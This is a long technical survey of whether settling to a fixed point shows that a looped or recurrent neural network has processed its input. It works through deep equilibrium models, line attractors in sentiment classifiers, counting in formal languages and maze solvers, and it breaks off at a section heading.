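For the update 0.5h + 3, q is 0.5 and the first step from 0 has length 3. The bound after t steps is therefore 6 × 0.5^t, which equals the distance to the fixed point at 6. After ten steps it is about 0.006.

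In another version of the bound, the remaining distance is at most q / (1 − q) times the length of the most recent step. With q = 0.5, the remaining distance is at most the length of that step, but with q = 0.99 it can be 99 times as long. The update 0.99h + 0.06 also has its fixed point at 6. Starting from 0, its first step has length 0.06 and leaves a distance of 5.94, so the state hardly moves even though it is still far from its fixed point.

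The theorem applies to each input separately, regardless of what the input means or what the right answer is. Random weights meet its condition if they are small enough.

The number of steps a network takes to settle may reflect the difficulty of its input, but it can also vary for unrelated reasons. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number depends on how strongly the update contracts and on how difficult the input is. Distance from the fixed point matters too. Starting from 0, the update 0.5h + x comes within 0.01 of its fixed point, 2x, after 10 steps if x is 3 and after 16 steps if x is 300. The second case takes longer because the state starts further from its fixed point, not because doubling 300 is harder than doubling 3.

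### Networks that define their output as a fixed point

In an ordinary deep network, the input passes through a stack of different layers. Looped networks apply the same layer repeatedly and can perform about as well. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that the state in such networks tends towards a fixed point as the number of loops grows. They proposed skipping the loops and calculating the fixed point directly.

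A deep equilibrium model has one update F with input injection. Its output is by definition a state h* for which F(h*, x) = h*, and this state goes to the readout. The model searches for h* with a root-finding method, which looks for a state where F(h, x) − h is zero. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which estimates from its previous steps how this difference changes with h, then moves to the state where the estimate predicts a difference of zero. The search starts at h = 0 and stops when the difference is small enough or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

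Training a network requires calculating how a change in the weights would change the output. In an ordinary network, this calculation goes back through every layer, so training has to store every intermediate state. In an equilibrium model, it needs only the fixed point, which takes much less memory. On WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million words, training one equilibrium model took 3.7 gigabytes of memory, against 9.0 for a comparable 18-layer network. The equilibrium model also predicted the next word slightly better, with a perplexity of 23.2 against 23.6 (lower is better).

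Bai and colleagues hypothesised, but did not prove, that their networks have fixed points for certain kinds of update, and they found that Broyden's method nearly always converged. By contrast, the state of an ordinary looped transformer tended to oscillate around the fixed point after 12 passes through the training data.

Accuracy fell when the search stopped too far from the fixed point, so settling matters in a sense. But training had fitted the readout to states near the fixed point, so we should expect it to do badly on other states. We would expect the same drop in a network that had learned to match surface features, if its readout had also learned from settled states.

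It is also unclear whether reaching the fixed point improves the answers. *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) compared equilibrium models for vision tasks with networks that apply the same layer a limited number of times. The simpler networks could be more accurate and use less computation.

### A guarantee for every input

The fixed point of a deep equilibrium model may not exist, or there may be several, in which case the model's output is not well defined. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, designed a version that always has exactly one. Its update is

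h(t+1) = σ(W h(t) + U x + b)

where W holds the weights between units, U holds the weights from the input, b is a constant, and σ is a simple function that acts on each unit separately. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

Their condition concerns W alone. For some positive number m and every vector v, the product of v with Wv must be at most (1 − m)|v|². They satisfy it by building W from two other matrices, A and B:

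W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

When we multiply v by Wv, the first term gives (1 − m)|v|², the second can only subtract from this, and the last two cancel. Training can therefore change A and B freely without breaking the condition.

For a network with one unit, the condition only requires W to be below 1. This is weaker than requiring a contraction, which for a single linear unit means that W lies between −1 and 1. Suppose W = −3, the input contributes 4, and σ is the ReLU. The theorem guarantees a fixed point, which is 1 because −3 × 1 + 4 = 1. But if we run the plain update from 0, the state alternates between 4 and 0 and never reaches the fixed point.

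Full updates fail here because they overshoot the fixed point, so Winston and Kolter use other methods to find it. The simplest is damping, which shortens each step. If each step moves only a fifth of the way to the state the full update would give, the states are 0.8, 0.96, 0.992, and they converge to 1. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) explains how this relates to contraction. If the state changes continuously instead of in jumps, a condition like Winston and Kolter's amounts to requiring that any two states move closer together.

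The condition does not involve the input, which only adds a constant to the update, so Winston and Kolter place no restriction on U. The network has exactly one fixed point for each input, whether it is a photograph of a dog, a blank image or random noise. If every number in U were 0, the network would still settle, but it would give the same answer to all three.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the best of these networks classified 89.0 per cent of the test images correctly. The network also has a single fixed point for each of the 11 per cent it got wrong, and the same solver is guaranteed to converge to it, so settling cannot help us find the errors.

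In two studies, networks became harder to settle as they learned their task, which is evidence against the idea that networks without a guarantee of settling may have to learn to settle. Winston and Kolter report that many layers satisfy their condition for guaranteed settling with ordinary starting weights, but that training normally moves the weights outside it. Even in networks that had to satisfy the condition, the solver needed more steps as training continued. Bai and colleagues also saw the number of steps grow, and suggested that training makes the update amplify differences between states more.

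### Classifiers that settle before training

These equilibrium models use a solver to find a fixed point, whereas an ordinary recurrent classifier runs for a set number of steps. Thorat, Doerig and Kietzmann (2023) asked in *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition* whether one can tell from such a classifier's state when it is "done with classification".

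The researchers trained networks to sort small colour photographs into 100 classes. Each network ran for ten steps and was trained to give the right class at every step. The researchers measured how far the network's state, the 512 numbers that feed into the readout, moved at each step. They also recorded the step from which the network classified an image correctly until the end.

Thorat and colleagues found that the state of their image classifiers moved less over time for all the images, at a rate that did not depend on when the classification became correct. If settling meant that a network had finished its work, the state for an image it gets right from step 2 onwards should move less at step 5 than the state for an image it gets right only from step 8. The movements also became smaller in networks with random weights, so the researchers attribute the shrinking to the architecture. Looped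 language models can also settle before training.

The comparison has two limits. First, it included only images that the network ended up classifying correctly and consistently. The network's best accuracy on test images was 53 per cent, so the selection probably left out about half of them, and the state may move differently for images that the network never gets right. Second, ten shrinking steps do not prove convergence. If a state keeps moving in the same direction by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, its tenth step is only a tenth as long as its first, but the total distance grows without limit. The experiment is good evidence that smaller movements do not mark the moment when the network gets an image right, but it is not evidence that the network has a stable fixed point.

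The state's position was more informative than its speed. The readout divides the possible states into zones, one for each class. States in the wrong zone tended to lie nearer to that zone's boundary than correctly classified states did to theirs. The misclassified states also already pointed more towards their own correct class than towards the correct classes of other misclassified images. Recurrence could therefore carry them into the right zone without moving them any further than it moved states that were already correctly classified.

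Thorat and colleagues then looked at networks without recurrence. Images that produced larger overall activity in these networks tended to be the ones the recurrent network classified correctly sooner. This relationship appeared in trained networks but not in one with random weights, so it is a better sign of what a network has learned than the shrinking movements, which appeared in both. But it shows only that some images fit the learned features better than others, and those features may still be superficial.

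### What the input can do to a settled state

If settling is not enough to show that a network has processed its input, the settled state must at least depend on the input in a useful way. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) examines what makes this dependence possible and compares looped networks with and without input injection, which he calls "recall".

Labovich shows that for almost all weights, the fixed points of a network without injection are isolated from each other. He has to assume that small changes to the state and the weights can together change the update in every direction, which he argues is a mild condition. A continuous line of fixed points would require an eigenvalue of exactly 1, because a disturbance along the line would neither grow nor shrink. For example, every number is a fixed point of the update h(t+1) = h(t), but multiplying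 h by 0.999 leaves only 0 as a fixed point. A network may still have a line along which the state moves so slowly that it appears to have stopped.

Without injection, the input can therefore only select one of the network's isolated fixed points. In the earlier example with attractors at 1 and −1, starts of 0.2 and 0.3 both converge to 1. The difference between them halves at every step, so after ten steps it is less than a thousandth of its original size. Labovich proves that, without injection, the effect of a small change in the input dies away exponentially near any stable fixed point. This also makes such networks hard to train, because training relies on tracing the effect of small changes.

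He concludes that networks without injection depend only very weakly on their input. But isolated fixed points need not be a serious limitation in themselves. A classifier with ten classes needs only ten attractors, and a Sudoku solver could in principle have one for every completed grid. The difficulty is arranging the basins so that each input leads to the right attractor.

With injection, the fixed point can move smoothly as the input changes. To see by how much, suppose the input changes by a small amount dx and the fixed point moves by dh*. The new point must also satisfy h* = F(h*, x), so

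dh* = (dF/dh) dh* + (dF/dx) dx

The first term on the right is the effect of the change in the state, and the second is the direct effect of the change in the input. Rearranging gives the sensitivity of the fixed point to the input:

dh*/dx = (I − dF/dh)⁻¹ dF/dx

Labovich proves that when the spectral radius of dF/dh at the fixed point is below 1, the sensitivity of the running state converges to this value. The settled state also stops depending on small changes to the starting state, which is a local form of path independence.

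For example, a network might update its state h to 0.5h + 3 + bx, where b is the weight on the input x. Then dF/dh is 0.5 and dF/dx is b, so the formula gives a sensitivity of b / (1 − 0.5) = 2b. The fixed point is 6 + 2bx.

| Input weight b | Fixed point if x = 1 | Fixed point if x = 2 | Sensitivity | Distance to fixed point at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 2 | halves |
| 0.01 | 6.02 | 6.04 | 0.02 | halves |
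| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | halves |

The three networks settle equally fast, but the input has no effect on the last one. Settling depends on dF/dh, while b affects only dF/dx. We could not work out b if we knew only how quickly the distance shrank.

Labovich writes in his paper that a contraction easily gives perfect attraction but is useless as an algorithm because its output is the same whatever the input. This is true if the input only sets the starting state. But if the input enters every update, a contraction has one fixed point for each input, and these can all be different. In the example, the update with b = 1 is a contraction, and its fixed point is 8 for one input and 10 for another.

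### Chess, Sudoku and prefix sums

Labovich tested his analysis by training small looped transformers on three tasks: finding the best next move in a chess puzzle, completing a Sudoku grid, and computing prefix sums. In the prefix-sum task, the network received a string of 0s and 1s and had to determine at each position whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even.

He trained the networks on easier problems with at most 30 loops, then ran them for 500 loops on harder ones. The chess puzzles were rated below 1600 in training and 1600 to 2000 in the harder set. The harder Sudokus were those on which a standard solving program backtracked most often. For prefix sums, the strings grew from 32 digits to 512. He trained each combination of several designs and learning rates ten times, and counted an answer only if it was completely correct. For comparison, he also trained networks with 15 separate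 layers and no loop.

The table gives the average percentage of harder problems solved by the best combination of each type.

| Task | Looped, with injection | Looped, without injection | 15 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 41.3 | 17.2 | 40.5 |
| Sudoku | 34.7 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Prefix sums | 99.9 | 0.0 | not compared |

Input injection helped a great deal on all three tasks. The most striking result was on prefix sums, where the best looped networks without injection solved 95 per cent of new 32-digit strings but none with 512 digits. Labovich's explanation is that the length of the string determines the size of the state, and so changes the set of fixed points. On this account, what the network had learned about choosing between fixed points at one length did not help at the other.

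One test for processing is whether a network succeeds beyond its training range, and the networks with injection passed a demanding version of it. An answer to a 512-digit string is right only if all 512 digits are right, so memorizing 32-digit examples would not be enough. This success is much better evidence of processing than the fact that a network settled. The chess result is harder to interpret, because a network with no loop did almost as well as the best looped one. A network therefore doesn't need to settle to acquire whatever ability these puzzles require.

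Labovich also examined the effect of rescaling the state after every step, which he calls outer normalisation. The best networks with this rescaling beat the best without it by 13 percentage points on hard Sudokus and 4.5 on hard chess puzzles. The rescaling also helped keep the fixed points stable. In one Sudoku network, the spectral radius at the settled states averaged 0.96, but it would have been 5.59 without the rescaling. This network's stability therefore depended on an operation that the designer had added.

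He reported both accuracy and convergence for 16 Sudoku networks. He ran each network on five puzzles from the easier set and counted how many times the state converged. The most accurate network solved 37.1 per cent of the hard puzzles but converged on only two of the five easier ones. Another converged on all five and solved 21.0 per cent of the hard puzzles. Two more converged on four of the five and solved none of the hard puzzles. The four networks that never converged solved only 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

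Five puzzles is a small sample, and the accuracy figures come from a different, harder set, so we can't tell from these results whether a network was more likely to be right on the puzzles where it converged. The results show that a network can converge on most puzzles it is given and still be useless on harder ones. It may be ignoring some of the clues or using them incorrectly.

Labovich says that his conditions are "necessary conditions rather than sufficient". Networks do worse without them, but meeting them does not guarantee success. The conditions are also local, so they describe what happens near a fixed point but not the size of its basin.

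Labovich counts a network as successful if it reaches a correct fixed point, because he wants networks that can run for any number of steps without getting worse. Such networks must be stable, but a network can get the right answer without stability, as the chess networks with 15 separate layers show.

### Sensitivity to the wrong thing

If a network's fixed point is sensitive to the input, the network isn't ignoring it, but the formula measures only the effect of very small changes. Sudoku clues are whole digits, so they can't change by small amounts. Suppose a network receives either 0 or 1, and its fixed point varies smoothly with the input, staying nearly flat around 0 and 1 but rising steeply around 0.5. The sensitivity at both permitted inputs is close to zero, yet the network settles into a different state for each. For tasks like this, the test has to change a whole clue and check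 where the state settles.

High sensitivity can also mislead us. Suppose a network must tell cows from camels using two numbers as input. The first, s, is 1 if the animal is shaped like a cow and −1 if it is shaped like a camel. The second, c, is 1 if the background is green and −1 if it is yellow. In every training photograph, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, so s and c are always equal.

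Suppose one network updates its state h to 0.5h + s, where s represents the shape in a photograph, and another updates it to 0.5h + c, where c represents the background. Both output "cow" if the settled state is positive. They settle at the same rate, and on every training photograph they reach the same fixed point and the correct answer. The first network's fixed point has a sensitivity of 2 to shape and 0 to background, and the second's has the reverse. The overall size of the sensitivity is 2 for both, so measuring only that would not distinguish them.

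Measuring the two sensitivities separately would distinguish the networks, but only because we already know that shape is what matters. A real photograph has thousands of pixels, none of them labelled "shape" or "background". A more practical test is to show both networks a cow standing on sand. The first settles at 2 and classifies it as a cow, while the second settles just as quickly at −2 and classifies it as a camel.

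## Sentiment classifiers that add up words along a line of fixed points

The networks discussed so far received their whole input at once. A recurrent network can also read a text one word per update, so its state is usually still moving when the next word arrives, and researchers have to search for its fixed points. In sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a review is favourable, they found fixed points close together along a line. The state's position along that line represents a running total of the good and bad words so far.

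### How to find fixed points in a trained network

Running a network until it stops reveals only stable fixed points. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that finds unstable ones as well. It holds the input x constant and defines, for any state h,

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

The quantity q is half the square of the distance the state would move in one step, so it is zero exactly at fixed points. An optimisation program starts from some state and adjusts it to make q as small as possible. With the update 2h + 3, for example, repeated steps move the state away from the fixed point at −3, but minimising q = ½(h + 3)² leads to −3 from any starting state.

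The next step is linearisation, which replaces the update near a fixed point h* with a simpler one:

next deviation ≈ J_rec × present deviation + J_inp × input

The deviation is the state minus h*. J_rec is the Jacobian, and J_inp is the corresponding matrix for the input, which gives the direction each input pushes the state.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three input lines was +1 or −1. They searched from 600 states that the network had visited and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three signs, like the stored patterns of an associative memory. Another 16 were saddle points, which are stable in every direction except one. When they gradually strengthened a pulse, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle point before it crossed to a different attractor. The saddle points therefore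 help explain how the network changes its memory, although it never settles at one.

In another network, a constant input selected one of 51 frequencies, and the network output a wave at that frequency. Its state circles indefinitely. The search found an unstable fixed point in the middle of each circle, and the eigenvalues there closely predicted the frequency. Fixed points can therefore help explain a network's computation even when its state never settles into one.

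The search also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero. A network that updates h to h + h² + 0.01 has no fixed point, because every step adds at least 0.01, but near 0 its state moves so slowly that it seems to have stopped. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) explains that we should expect such points in trained networks because training only rewards a network for holding a state as long as the task lasts, whereas a fixed point would hold it forever.

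Sussillo and Barak start their searches from states that the network visits in normal use, so they may miss fixed points elsewhere. Reducing q from different starting states can also lead to different end states, and researchers can't tell from the search whether they have found every fixed point. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) tested a different approximate search on a network with 17 known fixed points. Given the same amount of computation as an exact method, the search generally did not find them all. The results also depend on which input the researcher holds constant. For example, the wave generator's fixed points exist only with the matching input.

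Researchers also choose how slow a point must be to count as fixed. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses a threshold of q below 10⁻¹⁰, while *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) sets the limit at a speed orders of magnitude below the network's usual speed.

*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites a theorem that a linear approximation of a network's update behaves like the real update near a fixed point. The theorem covers only hyperbolic fixed points, at which no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1. This excludes a continuous line of fixed points like the one in sentiment classifiers, so researchers have to check the approximation by experiment.

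### A line that holds a running total

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied this method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 customer reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On each collection they trained a "vanilla" recurrent network, which has no gates, and three gated networks, the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate network. Gates control how much of its old state a network keeps at each step.

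When a trained LSTM was started from states it had reached while reading and given no further words, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps, so it is usually close to a fixed point while reading. A search with the input held at zero found about 500 fixed points for each kind of network. These lay along a thin curve that pointed in the direction the readout uses to tell positive from negative. The curve is an approximate line attractor, meaning that the state returns to the line if pushed off it but stays roughly where it is if pushed along it.

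The eigenvalues at a fixed point determine how long a disturbance to the network's state lasts. The disturbance is multiplied by an eigenvalue λ at every word, so its time constant is 1/|ln λ| words. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest-decaying disturbance at each fixed point had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. A typical Yelp review has about 175 words. After 175 more words, 84 per cent of a disturbance from the first word remains if the eigenvalue is 0.999, 17 per cent if it is 0.99, and practically nothing if it is 0.5.

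A sentiment classifier must be able to settle at many different fixed points, so that its resting state depends on all the words it has processed. A network that settles quickly to a single fixed point would therefore be bad at this task.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then measured how individual words move the state. Words such as "amazing" push it towards the positive end of the line and words such as "horrible" towards the negative end, while neutral words have little effect.

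A toy network can do the same with a single number h. For each word it reads, it adds v, the word's valence (how favourable it is), to h. When there is no word, v is 0, so every value of h is a fixed point. The table follows this network through a short review with invented valences.

| Word | Invented valence | State after the word |
|---|---|---|
| Great | +2 | 2 |
| food, | 0 | 2 |
| friendly | +1 | 3 |
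| staff, | 0 | 3 |
| slow | −1 | 2 |
| service. | 0 | 2 |

The state stops at 2, and a readout that checks whether it is above 0 correctly classifies the review as positive. The same six words in any other order also lead to 2, because addition ignores order. If "good" is worth 1, "bad" is worth −1 and every other word is worth 0, the network settles at 0 for both "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good", so the readout cannot distinguish the positive review from the negative one.

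A network that keeps such a tally does process the counts of good and bad words, because it turns the words into a quantity that its state carries and its output depends on. But the meaning of a review also depends on how its words combine, and a network that only adds them up is relying on local cues. Those cues are enough to classify most reviews correctly. A bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, classified 93.4 per cent of the Yelp test reviews correctly, compared with between 95.1 and 95.8 per cent for the networks with gates. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat all four kinds of recurrent network.

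Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the networks were mainly counting positive and negative words. They acknowledged that this could not explain why the gated networks did better on Yelp, and suspected that an unknown mechanism handled phrases such as "not bad". Their linear description predicted the next state with an error of about 10 per cent, but these errors built up over a review, and a classifier that ran on the linearised updates did much worse than the original.

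### How "not" changes the words after it

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for the missing mechanism. They first shuffled the words in the Yelp test reviews. A trained GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, to nearly the level of a bag-of-words model, so the GRU did use word order.

They then built a toy language with known rules. Five of its words were worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. An intensifier, like "extremely", doubled the value of the next word, and a negator, like "not", reversed the signs of the next four. A network learned to report the running total of random 50-word reviews. It had a line attractor, but the intensifier and the negator pushed its state off the line instead of along it. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", which is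 how long each word's effect lasted.

The same word changes the tally by a different amount when the network's state is away from the line. The earlier toy network can illustrate this if we add a second number m, the distance from the line, to the tally h. When a word with valence v arrives, h becomes h + (1 + m)v, and m then halves. The word "not" has no valence but sets m to −2. These numbers are also invented.

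| "good, not bad" | h | m | "bad, not good" | h | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | bad | −1 | 0 |
| not | 1 | −2 | not | −1 | −2 |
| bad | 2 | −1 | good | −2 | −1 |
| no more words | 2 | fades to 0 | no more words | −2 | fades to 0 |

While m is −2, the factor 1 + m is −1, so "bad" adds 1 instead of subtracting it, and the network now tells the two phrases apart. Once m has faded, the state is back on the line at 2, where the single word "great" would have left it. The resting state holds the total but no sign that the network handled a "not". To see how the network handled context, we have to look at how the state moves between resting states.

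Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had no list of such words for the GRU trained on Yelp, so they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp, the matrix that describes the effect of the next word. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero" and "five", which matter before "stars". After "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 steps. The places where such words sent the state varied almost entirely within a single plane.

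To test whether the network needs these movements, the researchers removed the part of the state that lay in the modifier directions at every step. The network could then no longer handle "not awesome" or "extremely awesome", though it still added up ordinary words. Its accuracy fell about as much as it did when they shuffled the words. Removing an equal number of random directions had almost no effect. The damage was limited to how the network processed context, which is strong evidence that it uses the movements off the line.

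They also added the mechanism to a bag-of-words model. The new model had 400 modifier words, whose influence on later words faded exponentially, and it gave extra weight to the beginnings and ends of reviews. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| Bag of words with context effects | 95.63 | 90.75 |
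| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |
| Vanilla network | 92.96 | 89.55 |

On Yelp, the additions recovered about 90 per cent of the GRU's advantage over the plain bag of words. This supports the explanation. It also shows that the task requires little grammar, since the effect of "not" in the new model fades with the number of words that follow, regardless of where the clause ends. The IMDB results are less clear, because the GRU barely beat the plain bag of words there and the new model beat the GRU.

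The vanilla network could not handle modifiers, and shuffling the words of a review did not lower its accuracy. Yet the 2019 study found approximate line attractors in vanilla networks too, although the one trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. An approximate line attractor therefore does not guarantee that a network takes context into account.

The GRU also did slightly worse when it had more time to settle. A positive or negative word moves the readout further at first than it does in the long run, and the excess takes about 50 steps to fade. Words near the end of a review therefore count for more. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 blank steps to every review before reading off the answer, the network misclassified 20 more test reviews and 1,000 more training reviews. The last part of settling can therefore remove useful information, although the loss was only 0.05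 percentage points on the test set.

Later work extends the line of fixed points to tasks with more than two categories. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts texts into N categories typically has attractors that form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories.

### When the count has to be exact

A sentiment classifier can tolerate a little drift, since a total of 1.9 gives the same answer as a total of 2, but some tasks require an exact count. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise strings from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by precise rules. One language contains strings of a's, then b's, then c's in equal numbers, such as aabbcc. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings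 of 41 to 500.

The researchers varied how closely the incorrect strings resembled correct ones. Some were random, and others differed from a correct string by edits to at most a quarter of its length. The closest kind kept the pattern but got the counts slightly wrong, as in abbbcc. A network can reject most random strings because their letters are in the wrong order, but it has to compare the counts to reject abbbcc.

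They tested LSTMs and second-order networks, in which each input symbol multiplies the state. As a control, they left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the readout. The table shows average accuracy over ten training runs on the language with a's, b's and c's.

| Incorrect strings | LSTM, fully trained | LSTM, readout only | Second-order, fully trained | Second-order, readout only |
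|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3 | 93.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| Edited | 90.2 | 78.6 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Counts slightly wrong | 74.4 | 74.5 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

With random incorrect strings, the test hardly requires counting, since an LSTM with random recurrent weights scores 93 per cent. The trained LSTM may therefore not have learned to count, even though it still works on strings far longer than those it was trained on. Success on longer inputs is good evidence of processing only if a shortcut would fail on them. With the incorrect strings closest to correct ones, training the whole LSTM gave no advantage on average. Some runs did learn something useful, since the best fully trained LSTM reached 87.5 per cent, against 75.6 for the best with only a trained readout.

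An LSTM could in principle count well. Its hidden state, which the readout uses, always stays between −1 and 1, but its cell state can grow without limit. The cell state can add a fixed amount for each a and subtract a fixed amount for each b, but the count is exact only if the two amounts are equal. If each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98, a correct string with 100 of each ends at 1, almost the same total as a single unmatched a.

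The readout also cannot distinguish large counts such as 10 and 11 in ordinary single-precision arithmetic. The hidden state depends on the hyperbolic tangent of the cell state, which flattens out near 1 for large values, and the hyperbolic tangents of 10 and 11 both round to exactly 1.

Dave and colleagues plotted the states of an LSTM as it read strings of brackets to see whether it counted them. The cell state changed steadily through a run of opening brackets, as a counter should, but the count collapsed when a closing bracket arrived. They attribute this to the training objective, which depends on the hidden state and so does not directly require the cell state to keep an accurate count.

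Dave and colleagues have less direct evidence about the stability of fixed points. They prove that a single unit with the update tanh(wh + b) can have three fixed points, and that the outer two are stable. With w = 2 and b = 0, for example, the stable points are at about −0.96 and 0.96, and the unstable one is at 0. They infer stability in the trained networks mainly from plots of the states and from how much accuracy varied between training runs. For the closest incorrect strings, the standard deviation of accuracy was 13.2 percentage points for the LSTM and 3.3 for the second-order network. But accuracy can vary between training runs for many reasons, and they did not search the trained networks for fixed points as Sussillo and Barak did.

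The single unit can hold either of two values for as long as necessary, because small errors die out, but it cannot store an arbitrary number. A line of fixed points can store any number within its range, but it does not correct errors along the line. Dave and colleagues conclude that second-order networks have stable states but lack the mechanism for counting. Even so, these networks averaged 82 per cent on the closest incorrect strings, while the LSTMs, which have a possible counter, averaged 74 per cent.

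## Maze solvers that settle on wrong paths or cycle around right ones

Solving a maze, like counting exactly, allows no drift, and bigger mazes take more work. A looped network trained only on small mazes must therefore make good use of extra steps to solve big ones. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained a network that does this and seems to settle as it solves them. It is probably the strongest case for treating settling as a sign that a network has processed its input.

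The recurrent network receives a maze as a picture and marks the pixels on the route from start to finish. It trained on 9 × 9 mazes, with at most 30 steps for each. Given about 1,000 steps, it solved 97 per cent of 59 × 59 mazes. Of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, it solved 74 and got a single pixel wrong in another 20. An ordinary network with separate layers, as deep as the recurrent one was in training, solved none of the 59 × 59 mazes.

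None of the looped networks without input injection solved a 59 × 59 maze either. The training method also helped. Bansal and colleagues ran the network for a random number of steps, treated the resulting state as a new starting point, and trained the network to find the route after a further random number of steps. A network trained this way can't rely on counting its steps, so it has to learn to improve whatever state it is in. Without this method, average accuracy on 59 × 59 mazes was 83 per cent.

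Networks without injection also became less accurate when they ran too long, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking. On 13 × 13 mazes, their accuracy peaked at about 86 per cent after some 40 steps, then fell sharply. Networks with injection stayed at the same accuracy, and their state changed less and less. The researchers concluded that these networks converge to fixed points and so need no rule for when to stop.

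After 50 steps, when the network had solved a 13 × 13 maze, they also replaced its state with one from a different maze. The network still found the route through the maze in its input every time, in about 29 steps, compared with 22 from its normal start.

A more revealing test used prefix sums (the running odd-or-even count that Labovich also used). Bansal and colleagues let a network solve a 48-digit string, then flipped one digit. The network corrected its answer, and the number of steps it needed fell steadily as the flipped digit got closer to the end of the string. A flip changes the right answer at every later position, so an early flip leaves more to correct. This is better evidence of processing than settling is, because the number of steps depended on how much of the answer had to change.

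Bansal and colleagues also gave the maze networks random noise instead of a maze. In the networks with injection, the state again moved less and less, although noise contains no route to find. So a slowing state doesn't by itself show that these networks have found a solution.

### The same end from every start

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a network path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same long-run behaviour whatever state it starts from. A network that recovers from a foreign state has this property. The update 0.5h + x is path independent because every starting state leads to 2x, but h + 1 is not, because the state always depends on where it began. Anil and colleagues hypothesize that, among networks that fit their training problems, the path-independent ones make better use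 of extra steps on harder problems.

Their measure, the asymptotic alignment score, compares where the network ends from different starts:

1. Run the network on inputs A and B, starting from zeros each time, and keep both final states.
2. Run it on A again from B's final state, and on B from A's.
3. For each input, take the cosine of the angle between its two final states, then average the results.

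A score of 1 means that, for each input, the final states all point in the same direction. The researchers used many inputs and ten starts for each.

The score can be too high because it is computed using only starting states that are final states for other inputs. Suppose one unit of a network never changes from its starting value. If the network starts from all zeros, that unit is 0 in the final state for every input, so swapping final states between inputs doesn't change it. The score could be 1, even though starting that unit at 5 would lead to a different final state.

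Anil and colleagues therefore also used an optimisation program to search for starting states that would lead to a different end state. One network, with a score of 0.32, solved 87 per cent of 13 × 13 mazes from its usual starting state when they stopped it after 12 steps, its best point. It solved none from the starting states that the program found. Another network, with a score of 1.00, solved every maze from both kinds of starting state.

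Anil and colleagues then compared networks that differed in depth, learning rate and training method. When the networks ran for long enough, those with higher scores were more accurate on prefix sums and mazes. The same was true for classifying blurred digits, inverting matrices and copying labels on a graph. They call the correlation strong, but show it in plots without giving coefficients.

To test whether the correlation was causal, the researchers retrained 12 of the prefix-sum networks in three ways. Starting half the training examples from random noise instead of zeros raised both the alignment score and the accuracy, as did varying the number of steps at random. Penalising the network when different starts led to similar final states lowered both.

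These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation, but the changes may have affected more than path independence. For example, varying the number of steps also trains a network on longer runs. The experiments covered only prefix sums.

Path independence doesn't show what information a network used to reach its answer. The classifier described earlier, which told cows from camels by background colour, is perfectly path independent and also fits its training photographs.

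Path independence does not require a fixed point either. Under plain updates, one maze network's state often ended in a limit cycle, but its answers were still correct. It solved 99.98 per cent of mazes this way and 99.97 per cent with Broyden's method, the solver that deep equilibrium models use. The distance between the points of a cycle was only 0.9 per cent of the state's size on 9 × 9 mazes and 1.5 per cent on 25 × 25 mazes. These states would have counted as settled under the rule for Huginn, which accepts changes below 2 per cent.

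Anil and colleagues also looked at individual runs on prefix sums, using the networks trained with mixed starts. Some runs nearly reached a fixed point, some entered a cycle, and some diverged. The runs that diverged usually gave wrong answers. The others usually gave correct ones, and it made little difference whether they settled or cycled.

### One network that stops and one that alternates

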